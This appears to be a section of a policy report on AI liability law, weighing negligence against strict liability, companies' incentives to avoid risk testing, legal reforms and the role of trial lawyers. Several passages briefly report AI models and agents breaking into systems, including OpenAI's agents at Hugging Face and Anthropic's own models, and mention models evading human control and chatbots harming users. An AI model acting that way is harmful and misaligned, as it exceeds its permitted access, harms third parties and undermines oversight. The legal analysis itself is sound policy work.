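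The shared fund may be more useful than the cap. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies partly liable for each other's catastrophic failures. Each company would then want its competitors to be safe and have a reason to share methods of controlling AI. American nuclear operators did something similar after Three Mile Island, when they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and spread good practice. Fear of stricter regulation probably influenced them at least as much as the insurance fund did.

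Shared liability would also raise more money, though not nearly enough for the worst cases. Five companies worth $1 trillion each could cover only half of a $10 trillion catastrophe, even if they gave up everything they had. A careful company might object to paying for harm caused by a reckless rival it could not stop.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Even after one round of pharmacists' checks, the chatbot company's users would still face $2 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would pay for that harm. Under negligence, the victims would bear it, so the company would ignore it when deciding whether to offer medical advice at all. Shavell concludes that, in general, negligence can make people careful but lets them do too much of a dangerous activity.

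Weil gives the example of a pedestrian hit by an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover the decision to go ahead. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself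 by arguing that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks that argument would invite punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan is probably right that a court could condemn a reckless release. But *Lance* concerned a diet drug the company had already withdrawn, and a judge may be much less willing to condemn an AI model that millions of people still use. His reply is also weaker against Weil's point about research. A developer can't be negligent for failing to use a safety method that nobody has invented, but if it is strictly liable, it saves money by inventing one. Shavell likewise gives research as an example of something courts find hard to include in a standard of care.

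#### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, though they collect only part of the benefit. Suppose the chatbot's medical answers earn the company $3 million and give users another $50 million of benefit that they don't pay for. The company spends $2 million on checking, and $2 million of expected harm remains. Under negligence, the company makes a $1 million profit and keeps offering the answers. Under strict liability, it loses $1 million, so it makes the chatbot refuse medical questions, and users lose the $50 million of benefit.

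Weil and Shavell (2018, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*) would combine strict liability with subsidies to deal with this. But a general grant for AI development would not help, because the company would receive it whether or not the chatbot answered medical questions. The government would have to reward particular kinds of answer in particular circumstances. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could design such a scheme, or that one will soon try.

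Under strict liability, a developer also gets no credit for defensive uses. A published model that finds flaws in software might help criminals do $1 billion of damage and help defenders prevent $3 billion. The developer would pay for the damage and receive nothing for the attacks it helped prevent. A court applying negligence could weigh the harm against the benefit and decide that publishing the model was reasonable.

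Misuse is another problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. If developers were strictly liable for everything people did with their models, this model's developer would have to pay for the theft. Weil's proposal is narrower, because he mainly wants strict liability for systems whose makers can't predict or control their behavior. He also replies that developers can often make a model safer without making it much less useful, and that strict liability would push them to do so. His reply is convincing in cases like a chatbot that could send difficult dosage questions to a pharmacist, but it is weaker for a skill like finding software flaws, where the same ability causes both the harm and the benefit.

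#### Which rule works better near bankruptcy?

Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when the company can't pay in full. Under strict liability, the $5 billion precaution saves the developer only $1 billion in expected damages, because it cuts the chance of losing $1 trillion from 0.6% to 0.5%, and the developer must still pay if the harm occurs. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution has been careful, so it owes nothing even if the harm occurs. It therefore avoids the full 0.6% chance of losing $1 trillion, which is worth $6 billion, more than the precaution costs.

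Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that better testing might save the company in court even after a disaster. That argument fails if the company is strictly liable and any disaster would bankrupt it.

The advantage would disappear if the original risk were 0.4%, because the developer would avoid only $4 billion of expected liability and would again skip the precaution. The calculation also assumes that a careless company pays for the whole disaster, but a plaintiff must normally prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. Here it would have prevented only about one such disaster in six, so the plaintiff could not show that it would probably have prevented this one. If a court applied the usual test strictly, it would not hold the company liable, and the company would then have no financial reason to take the precaution.

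### Has liability reduced accidents in other industries?

Economists have mostly studied common accidents, and their results are mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998, when some introduced no-fault laws that limited drivers' liability to one another. They estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by several percent. They also found that traffic deaths rose when more drivers were insured, as Shavell's theory predicts when insurers can't watch their customers drive. But a RAND study by David Loughran (2001) found no such effect from no-fault laws.

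Hospitals provide better evidence of deterrence. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Preventable injuries to patients gradually became more common there than in states without new caps.

Evidence from small aircraft suggests that liability can make accidents more likely. A 1994 law ended most manufacturers' liability for small planes more than eighteen years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that planes had fewer accidents after they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer. This matters less for AI when the victim is a stranger, such as someone whose computer was hacked with a model, because the victim had no say in how anyone used the model.

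The evidence on strict liability is also divided. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced most negligence suits by injured workers with workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault. James Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Price Fishback (1987) found that deaths in coal mines rose. Miners often worked far from any supervisor, so mine owners may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise everyone.

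Lawsuits can also improve safety without large awards. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that plaintiffs' investigations have directly led to car recalls, and several studies that found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays. If so, the constitutional limit on punitive damages would matter less for ordinary injuries. Fear of reputational damage would not help much with a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more reputation than it has.

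Damages can deter useful activities too. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine helped drive most American manufacturers out of the market, including some whose vaccines were probably not to blame for the injuries. In 1986 Congress moved most vaccine claims to a no-fault fund financed by a tax on each dose. According to research that Ramakrishnan cites, the change revived vaccine development and partly stabilized prices.

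None of these studies measures how companies respond to the risk of a disaster that has never happened. The nearest evidence concerns toxic substances that cause disease decades after exposure. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small companies multiplied in hazardous industries as liability for such diseases grew. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Large companies had apparently moved dangerous work into firms with little to lose. A frontier developer could try the same thing by paying a small contractor to run its riskiest tests. Shavell's remedy is to hold the larger company liable for the contractor's accidents as well, if it has some control over how the contractor works.

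## Does liability discourage developers from looking for risks and reporting them?

A company can also lower its expected damages by not finding out how dangerous its product is. When a developer finds a danger in testing, it creates a written record that plaintiffs can demand in discovery. Ramakrishnan thinks this gives developers a reason to test less, look less closely at bad results and tell outsiders less. Fear of bad publicity already discourages all three, and he expects the threat of damages to discourage them further.

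Suppose a chatbot has been making some users delusional. It has already done $100 million of harm, and will do another $200 million unless the company fixes it. Assume for simplicity that the company must pay whenever victims prove that the chatbot caused their injuries. Without a proper study, they have a 20% chance of proving it, so the company expects to pay $60 million. A $1 million study would reveal the fault, and the company could then fix it cheaply. But victims would obtain the study, and their chance of proving the earlier harm would rise to 70%. The company would then expect to pay $70 million for that harm, plus $1 million for the study. Doing the study would therefore prevent $200 million of harm but leave the company $11 million worse off.

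The answer changes if victims could prove their case without the company's help. If they had a 60% chance of doing so to begin with, the company would expect to pay $180 million without the study, so the study would be well worth its cost. A company gains most from staying ignorant when outsiders have little chance of finding out what happened.

### Is the problem worse under negligence or strict liability?

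Under negligence, a plaintiff has to prove carelessness, and a company's own test results may be the best evidence of it. Strict liability makes that evidence unnecessary, so the company has less reason to avoid creating it. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem. Even a strictly liable company would fear documents that made it look callous, because they could lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but he thinks this would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone often deters too little.

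Evidence of causation is more damaging to a company under strict liability than under negligence, because victims win once they prove that the product hurt them, even if the company was careful. In the chatbot example, the study adds $50 million to the expected damages for past harm under strict liability. Under negligence, it would add only $25 million if the company had an even chance of persuading a jury that it had been careful. But the study might also show how easily the company could have found the fault earlier. If that raised the chance of a finding of carelessness from 50% to 90%, the study would add $53 million, slightly more than under strict liability.

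Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it can log what users do, and the victims of a cyberattack could use the logs to show that the attacker relied on this model. If it publishes the weights, there are no logs, and the victims may never be able to prove the connection. Negligence and strict liability therefore both reward publication, the riskier choice. But under negligence, unlike strict liability, the developer also has to worry that a jury will consider publication itself careless.

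### Why does this matter more for AI?

Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods face regulators who can require tests, reports and recalls. AI developers have faced much less regulation of this kind, so they have more freedom to decide which risks to look for. Ramakrishnan considers it unwise to assume that AI developers are much more selfless than other manufacturers, though he doesn't think they care only about money.

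Outsiders also have a harder time studying the risks of AI when developers don't. A university toxicologist can buy a solvent and test it on mice, but outside researchers can't test a model that a developer uses only internally. The developers also have most of the leading expertise. Some of the worst dangers, such as a model that evades human control or helps someone build a biological weapon, are still poorly understood. Ramakrishnan suggests that learning more about them may be the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and he finds it disturbing that tort law may hinder it.

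### Might a company facing ruin take bigger risks?

Ramakrishnan also worries that a developer that has caused a disaster might engage in what economists call "gambling for resurrection" while it waits for the courts to decide what it owes.

Suppose the developer has $100 billion and expects to lose a $150 billion case. If it carries on cautiously, its shareholders will end up with nothing. If it rushes out a more powerful model, it has a 20% chance of earning $200 billion, which would let it pay the victims and keep $150 billion. It also has an 80% chance of earning nothing and doing another $100 billion of harm. The gamble is worth an average of $30 billion to the shareholders, but it is a bad bet for society as a whole, because it earns an average of $40 billion and does an average of $80 billion of harm.

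Many American savings and loan associations behaved this way in the 1980s. High interest rates had made them insolvent, regulators let them stay open, and some put insured deposits into speculative property. The collapse cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

A developer in this position would have less reason to gamble under negligence, because it might still win the first case and new recklessness could turn the jury against it. If it filed for bankruptcy, a judge would have to approve unusual transactions, but training the next model might count as ordinary business for an AI company and so not need approval. Ramakrishnan is especially concerned because developers are already racing to build superhuman AI, so a desperate company could gamble just by going faster.

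### What makes ignorance risky?

A company that deliberately avoids testing may be negligent for that reason alone. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld an award over the death of an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos for decades. The manufacturers had never tested how their products affected such workers. The court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and, as part of that duty, must test its products.

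The plaintiff still has to show that the missing test would have made a difference, which is hard when nobody knows what it would have found. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. If judges treated untested AI models the same way, developers would gain less by not testing.

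Discovery can also expose what a company chose not to publish. The Markup's *We're Basically Pushers* (2026) describes embarrassing internal conversations, particularly at Meta, that came out in lawsuits over children's use of social media. A Reuters story reproduced by Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reports an allegation in court filings that Meta buried "causal" evidence of harm and shut down the research. Such stories may lead other companies to be more open or to write less down.

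Other laws require companies to disclose risks whether or not anyone sues. Anthropic had to describe its main risks to investors before selling shares, and California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), a law firm's memo, warns that people can compare these reports with a company's securities filings, sales material and earnings calls, and that if they differ, the company may face claims under both the AI statutes and the law on fraud or consumer protection. This makes it risky to tell regulators one thing and investors another, but it does much less about a danger the company never investigated, since both accounts will omit it.

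### Do companies really avoid creating evidence?

The most direct evidence comes from Meta, though it concerns social media and virtual reality rather than frontier AI. Sattizahn (2025), a researcher there for more than six years, told a US Senate committee in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage. He said they often told him a study could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge, and had researchers redesign studies to collect less incriminating data. He also said that after Frances Haugen, another employee, leaked internal research in 2021, lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published at Meta.

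Meta denied that its lawyers edited results, and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that the number means little if the studies are designed to avoid finding harm. He is a critic of the company, but five other current or former researchers joined his disclosure, which included thousands of pages of documents. His account doesn't show how much of the lawyers' caution came from fear of damages, since the bad publicity and congressional hearings that followed Haugen's leak could also have made them cautious.

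A judge later found written evidence that legal risk was a motive. Opponents in a lawsuit normally can't demand a client's conversations with a lawyer about legal advice, but this privilege doesn't cover advice sought to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court used this exception in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* to order Meta to hand over four documents from 2022 and 2023. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third described efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health. Williams found only probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice for misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta denied deleting or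 destroying any findings.

Two California courts looked at the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta's appeal, summarizes their reasons. The federal court noted that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state court held that advice about the direction of future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July 2026, Washington's appeal court declined to overturn Williams's order, holding that it was not a clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which is a much weaker endorsement than agreeing with her.

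The California rulings are less reassuring than they may sound, because they protect a company that asks its lawyers whether to run a study and then doesn't run it. In its brief, the Chamber defends such caution as routine and cites a guide for corporate lawyers on how to avoid creating the "Internal Document from Hell".

#### Evidence from cybersecurity

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about how companies respond to cyberattacks. None of the twenty-three lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Many of the lawyers blamed a 2020 ruling that made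 Capital One, a bank, give plaintiffs the report on its data breach.

Lawyers were particularly wary of written recommendations. One said that if investigators listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a later plaintiff could point to the other six. Investigators said that complicated recommendations were hard to explain aloud, that lawyers often made mistakes when passing them on, and that technical staff had trouble getting money for repairs no expert had recommended in writing. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the company had behaved well, so the worst failures were the least well documented.

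Schwarcz and colleagues found much less evidence that companies avoided testing before an attack, although several lawyers tried to prevent audits that would make a client look bad. Route Fifty's article on the research, *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), reports that people generally thought the benefits of preventive work far outweighed the danger of creating evidence.

AI developers may follow the same pattern, testing fairly freely before release and becoming secretive once something goes wrong. But a company that tests its own network mainly protects itself, while testing whether an AI model could help terrorists mostly benefits others. Fear of creating evidence could therefore more easily deter AI developers from testing.

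#### Evidence from AI developers

So far, lawsuits have not stopped frontier developers from disclosing risks. Two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, even though the figure was bound to interest plaintiffs' lawyers. OpenAI also published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models.

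Safety reports have sometimes been late or missing. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company mentioned lawsuits, and haste is at least as good an explanation as fear of liability. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they decided not to run, so there is little evidence of how liability affects AI developers. VandeHei and Allen may still be right that company lawyers will push for less candor, since the most honest companies give plaintiffs the most evidence.

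### Which changes to the law might help?

Ramakrishnan lists four changes that only legislators could make. The simplest is to charge extra damages when a developer loses a case over a harm that it failed to discover or disclose, or did not make a reasonable effort to discover or disclose. In the delusion example, doubling the damages would raise the expected cost of ignorance from $60 million to $120 million, so the company would pay for the study. But the penalty works worst for the harms that outsiders are least likely to discover. If victims had only a 5% chance of proving their case without the study, the expected cost of ignorance would be just $30 million, even with doubled damages.

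Legislators could also impose extra damages if the developer had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of danger. This would help when managers prefer not to know about risks, because someone else would decide what to examine. Legislators could instead reduce damages for companies that hire auditors. Developers would probably prefer this, but victims would receive less compensation, and a company might look for the least demanding auditor. Either way, the auditor needs enough access and independence to find and report problems.

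For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan also suggests making officers and directors personally liable if the company had not hired such outsiders. Officers and directors could pay only a tiny part of the damage, but they would have a reason not to gamble because they would still have something to lose after the company had lost everything. Companies usually buy insurance for their directors, so legislators would have to limit that insurance for personal liability to have much effect.

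His last suggestion applies when a developer causes a catastrophe after neglecting a specific precaution that a comparable company used. If the precaution might plausibly have prevented the disaster, the developer would owe penalties or extra damages, and its officers could be personally liable. Victims would no longer have to prove that the precaution would probably have worked. The rule would also make it risky for a developer to ignore its rivals' safety research, but it would not address a danger that the whole industry had neglected.

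#### Protecting reports and repairs

These penalties discourage companies from staying silent, and legislators could also reduce the legal risk of being candid. Schwarcz and colleagues would stop plaintiffs from obtaining the documents a company writes while responding to a cyberattack, even if it shares them with insurers or regulators. To keep companies accountable, they would also require them to report serious attacks in more detail, and perhaps to automatically preserve logs and other raw evidence for plaintiffs. Under a similar rule for AI, Hugging Face could get the records of what OpenAI's agents did, but not the engineers' frank discussion of what went wrong. Schwarcz and colleagues would not protect tests done before an incident, because they found so little evidence that companies were avoiding such tests.

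American law already does something similar for air crashes. Neither side in a damages suit may use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the cause, though both may use its investigators' factual findings. People can therefore help the board without worrying that its conclusions will be used in court to decide who pays.

A company doesn't have to leave a dangerous model unchanged until its lawsuits are over, because the law already gives repairs some protection. In federal courts, Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but they can still use them for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness (Justia, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*).

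The rule fits AI imperfectly. The official notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) explain that it covers only changes made after the injury in the case. A carmaker may redesign a part after one crash, but a chatbot company changes its models constantly while millions of people use them, so a fix made after one person's injury will come before another's. If the second person was still using the old version, the rule would not keep evidence of the fix out of that person's case.

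Courts also disagree about whether the rule covers the investigation that led to a repair, and many let plaintiffs use that investigation as evidence. A developer can therefore fix a model fairly safely, but plaintiffs may be able to use its written account of why the model needed fixing. Schwarcz and colleagues propose similar protection for a company's response to a cyberattack.

### Is regulation necessary, or would better records be enough?

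Ramakrishnan thinks his four changes deserve consideration but doubts that any version of liability could remove these incentives. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and that regulators or independent experts would need the power to check the developers' work before anyone is hurt. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and suggested that detailed rules might be premature. He now says that highly dangerous abilities are emerging while knowledge of how to control them is still at an early stage.

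Requiring tests would help because a developer could no longer save money by staying ignorant of risks. Plaintiffs might still obtain the results, so a company would have reason to do only the minimum testing and interpret the findings in its own favor. The regulator would need people who could tell when a test was too easy.

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues see much less conflict between safety and a company's legal interests. They argue that thorough records lower a careful developer's legal risk, because it can prove what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead. OpenAI has tried this defense against the Raines, who allege that it squeezed months of safety testing into a week. It cited a published scorecard as evidence that GPT-4o had passed its tests.

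Kierans and colleagues also argue that missing records can be evidence of carelessness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues think a company without such a plan may already be breaching its duty of care. They go too far in treating the framework as the accepted standard of practice, since NIST lets companies apply it as they see fit. But a jury could reasonably ask why a company that warns of catastrophe had no plan to halt its system.

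Their best evidence comes from nuclear power. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can substantially reduce its liability and help it get insurance. They also cite aviation, where software makers must document their work in enough detail for the authorities to audit it. But regulators require much of the record-keeping in both industries, so these examples support Ramakrishnan's case for regulation at least as well as the case for voluntary openness.

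Good records help a company most when it finds a danger and fixes it before anyone is hurt. The company has much less reason to want them when a test shows that its product has already injured people or has a fault nobody knows how to repair. Kierans and colleagues propose capping certified developers' liability in return for thorough documentation. That might persuade a company to look for such faults, but if a disaster caused more damage than the cap covered, victims would not be fully compensated. Kierans and colleagues accept that tort law can't prevent every harm and needs regulation alongside it.

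## Should trial lawyers have a large part in governing AI?

In the United States, trial lawyers file most of the lawsuits that are supposed to make AI companies careful. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI alone faced about 80 tort and state suits, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). Trial lawyers choose their clients, and their advice largely determines what to allege and when to settle, so their incentives affect which AI risks the courts deal with.

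### Who brings the cases?

A few organizations file many of the suits. Edelson PC, which represents the Raines, became known for privacy class actions. Matthew Bergman, who had spent much of his career on asbestos cases, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021 and later represented Megan Garcia. The nonprofit Tech Justice Law partnered with him in that case. Bernard and Hendrix report that the nonprofit filed four complaints against OpenAI in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones.

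The American Association for Justice, called the Association of Trial Lawyers of America until 2006, is the trial lawyers' lobby in Washington. It has long opposed preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, when this would take away injured people's claims. Its members have a financial interest in preserving state claims against AI companies. The families who are suing share that interest because Congress has given them no federal alternative.

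The clearest link between trial lawyers and the AI safety movement is Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general. In March 2026, his new firm sued OpenAI on behalf of a Pennsylvania woman who says ChatGPT made her severely mentally ill (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). In November, he and a lawyer from LASST asked a court to freeze frontier AI development. One of their clients, the Alliance for Secure AI, campaigns about the risks of advanced AI.

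Such alliances can create a conflict when a bereaved family wants to accept a confidential settlement but a campaign group wants a public trial and a precedent. Under American ethics rules, the client decides whether to settle, even if somebody else is paying the lawyer.

### Whom have the states hired?

State attorneys general also use private lawyers. On April 29, 2026, Iowa's office asked for permission to hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingent fee to investigate and possibly sue OpenAI. Its letter, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), says that the claims would be new and expensive to pursue and that competitive procurement was not feasible. It leaves the fee to a separate agreement.

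Iowa was one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix report that all eight have the same counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Kibler Fowler & Cave, which represents Iowa, therefore probably represents the other seven too, though Iowa's letter concerns only Iowa. Florida's outside counsel is Keller Postman, which had already helped Texas win $1.4 billion from Meta in a privacy case (Keller Postman, *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has since sued OpenAI and Altman too.

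Private firms that sue on behalf of states can earn enormous fees. Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) reports that Norton Rose Fulbright stood to earn up to $371 million, or 27%, from a proposed $1.38 billion settlement between Texas and Google. Edelson's contracts with states typically give it 20%. Arizona, another of the eight states suing OpenAI, limits a private firm to 5% on recoveries of $25 million or more and to $50 million in total, and requires a government lawyer to keep control of the case (LegalFix's *Section 41-4803*).

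Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, defends paying outside law firms contingency fees because his consumer team has only six or seven lawyers and the state risks no taxpayer money if it loses. Critics say the firms are choosing the states' priorities. Douglas Gansler, a former Maryland attorney general who now advises companies, told Bloomberg Government that law firms "always shop cases to the AGs".

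Trial lawyers have traditionally given most of their donations to Democrats, but seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes. Party affiliation is therefore a poor predictor of who will support suits against AI companies.

### Would broad liability hold back software?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, thinks giving trial lawyers a large part in governing AI could halt the industry's dynamism. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that innovative American industries have often been protected from tort suits, and lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell towers and social media. Software has been hard to sue over because it seldom injures anyone physically, nobody has settled how careful a programmer must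 be, and users accept contracts that disclaim all liability. Ball thinks most people who want to change this are sincere, but he writes that some are trial lawyers, who, like other businesspeople, "enjoy expanding their total addressable market".

Not all of his examples support leaving victims without a claim. A company that launches a rocket must carry up to $500 million of insurance against claims by strangers, and the federal government may pay for some of the damage above that.

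Ball would rely mainly on contracts. Before a business used an AI agent, its own AI system would negotiate with the developer's over who pays for which mistakes. A florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less, because mistakes in a hospital can do more harm. The contract could also provide money for injured outsiders. In return for taking part, the developer would be immune from tort claims.

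Readers who replied on Hyperdimensional said this didn't answer the main question, which is who pays when a careless developer injures someone it has no contract with. One argued that making a blameless victim bear the loss is also a policy choice, and an inefficient one when the developer could more easily have prevented the injury. Suppose a florist's agent does $5 million of damage to another company's computers, and the florist's contract with the developer sets aside $1 million for outsiders. If the developer were immune from tort claims, the other company would lose $4 million because of a contract it didn't sign. Hugging Face and the Tumbler Ridge victims also had no contract that could have protected them.

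Ball answered that safety advocates think too much about strangers and too little about the everyday risks that businesses and their insurers face. He accepted that contracts would not deal with catastrophes and might not deal with some rarer injuries to outsiders. For those harms, he is open to a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they met a regulator's standards or the industry's best practices. The reader objected that relying on the industry's best practices would let companies with a financial interest set the standard for their own conduct. Under current law, jurors can decide that an industry's standard is too low. Ball doesn't want to leave such technical questions to "random judges and juries", so the two men disagree mostly about who should decide what counts as reasonable care.

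### How much of the money reaches victims?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the cost of litigation. Its paper *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* claims that tort costs grew by 7% a year between 2016 and 2022, nearly twice as fast as the economy, and that seventy to eighty cents of every dollar goes to lawyers and administration.

The 7% matches a 2024 study that the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, did for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits. Brattle put total tort costs at $529 billion in 2022, or about $4,200 for each household. But the economy grew by more than 5% a year over the same period before adjusting for inflation, so tort costs grew about a third faster than the economy, not twice as fast. The total includes car-accident claims and the compensation itself,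 which is a cost to the defendant but a benefit to the victim.

R Street's claim that overhead takes seventy to eighty cents of each dollar looks too high. An earlier edition of the Chamber's own study found that 53 cents reached claimants. In 2003 Tillinghast-Towers Perrin, a consultancy that worked for insurers, put the claimants' share at 46 cents, with 22 cents for economic losses and 24 cents for pain and suffering. R Street's figure would be about right only if payments for pain and suffering counted as overhead. Even in notoriously expensive asbestos litigation, RAND estimated that claimants kept about 42 cents.

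Lawsuits are still an expensive way to help people when around half the money goes to running the system. Suppose AI suits cost companies $100 million and victims receive $50 million. The other $50 million is worth spending if the suits prevent $80 million of injuries, but not if they prevent only $20 million. In that case, a compensation fund might help the same victims for much less.

R Street also argues, reasonably, that lawsuits are too slow to guide a fast-moving technology and favor large companies that can afford them. But it complains that arbitration clauses and restrictions on class actions keep many injured people out of court, which suggests that some victims have too little access to litigation. R Street would prefer published safety information, supervised testing of new products, industry standards and quicker ways to settle disputes. Better information would help customers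 choose a safer product, but would do less for people harmed by products they don't use.

Some of the expense of lawsuits comes from American procedure rather than the rules on liability. In an exchange on Hyperdimensional, Ball called strict product liability unique to the United States, and a reader corrected him by citing Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987. European countries have similar rules, but they rarely use civil juries or award punitive damages. A legislature could therefore make lawsuits cheaper without ending developers' liability.

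### Can judges and juries understand the technology?

*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by AI law scholar Kevin Frazier, gives reasons to doubt that trial lawyers should have a large part in governing AI. Frazier argues that people have not yet settled what they expect of AI, that safety practices are still changing, and that judges without technical expertise could push the technology in directions nobody intended. He thinks state legislators and attorneys general may lack that expertise too, so he wants Congress to set national rules.

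Frazier nevertheless calls suits like Garcia's "unquestionably warranted". Once Garcia had sued, Judge Conway could not wait for Congress to act. Dismissing the case because the technology was too new would also have affected the industry, because companies would have learned that they could release such apps without facing liability for the consequences.

Medical malpractice claims give some idea of how well the legal system handles technical disputes. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims, most of which had ended without a trial. Patients received money in 73% of the claims in which the reviewers thought a medical error had caused an injury, and in 28% of those in which they found no error. These outcomes were much better than chance, but about a quarter of them contradicted the reviewers' judgment. The system may do worse with frontier AI, which has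 far fewer independent experts and less agreement about good practice.

The lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, show how much damage such mistakes can do. Families sued because they believed the drug had caused birth defects, and some juries agreed, although studies found no good evidence of a link. The manufacturer withdrew it in 1983, and American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again thirty years later. In one of the Bendectin cases, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court required federal judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable before jurors hear the testimony. That rule should keep some bad science about AI out of court.

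Juries also judge with hindsight. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) told participants about a city deciding whether to pay for a bridge operator in winter to reduce the risk of a flood. Among those who didn't know what would happen, 24% thought the city should pay. Among those who were told that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to pay. Later experiments found hindsight bias in judges too, so taking cases away from juries would not solve the problem.

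### Do lawyers pursue the most dangerous conduct?

A contingency lawyer looks for a defendant with money, evidence that will persuade a jury, and badly injured clients, preferably many with similar cases. Suicides involving chatbots fit this description well. But if a laboratory secures a dangerous model poorly and nobody steals it, there is no injured client and so no fee, even if the carelessness created a 1% chance of $10 billion of harm.

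Lawyers who choose cases for the money still often respond to real harm, because worse injuries bring larger damages. But they respond only to injuries that have already happened, and only when the victims can sue. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says tort law works well when harm is concentrated and poorly when it is spread thinly over many people, as with pollution.

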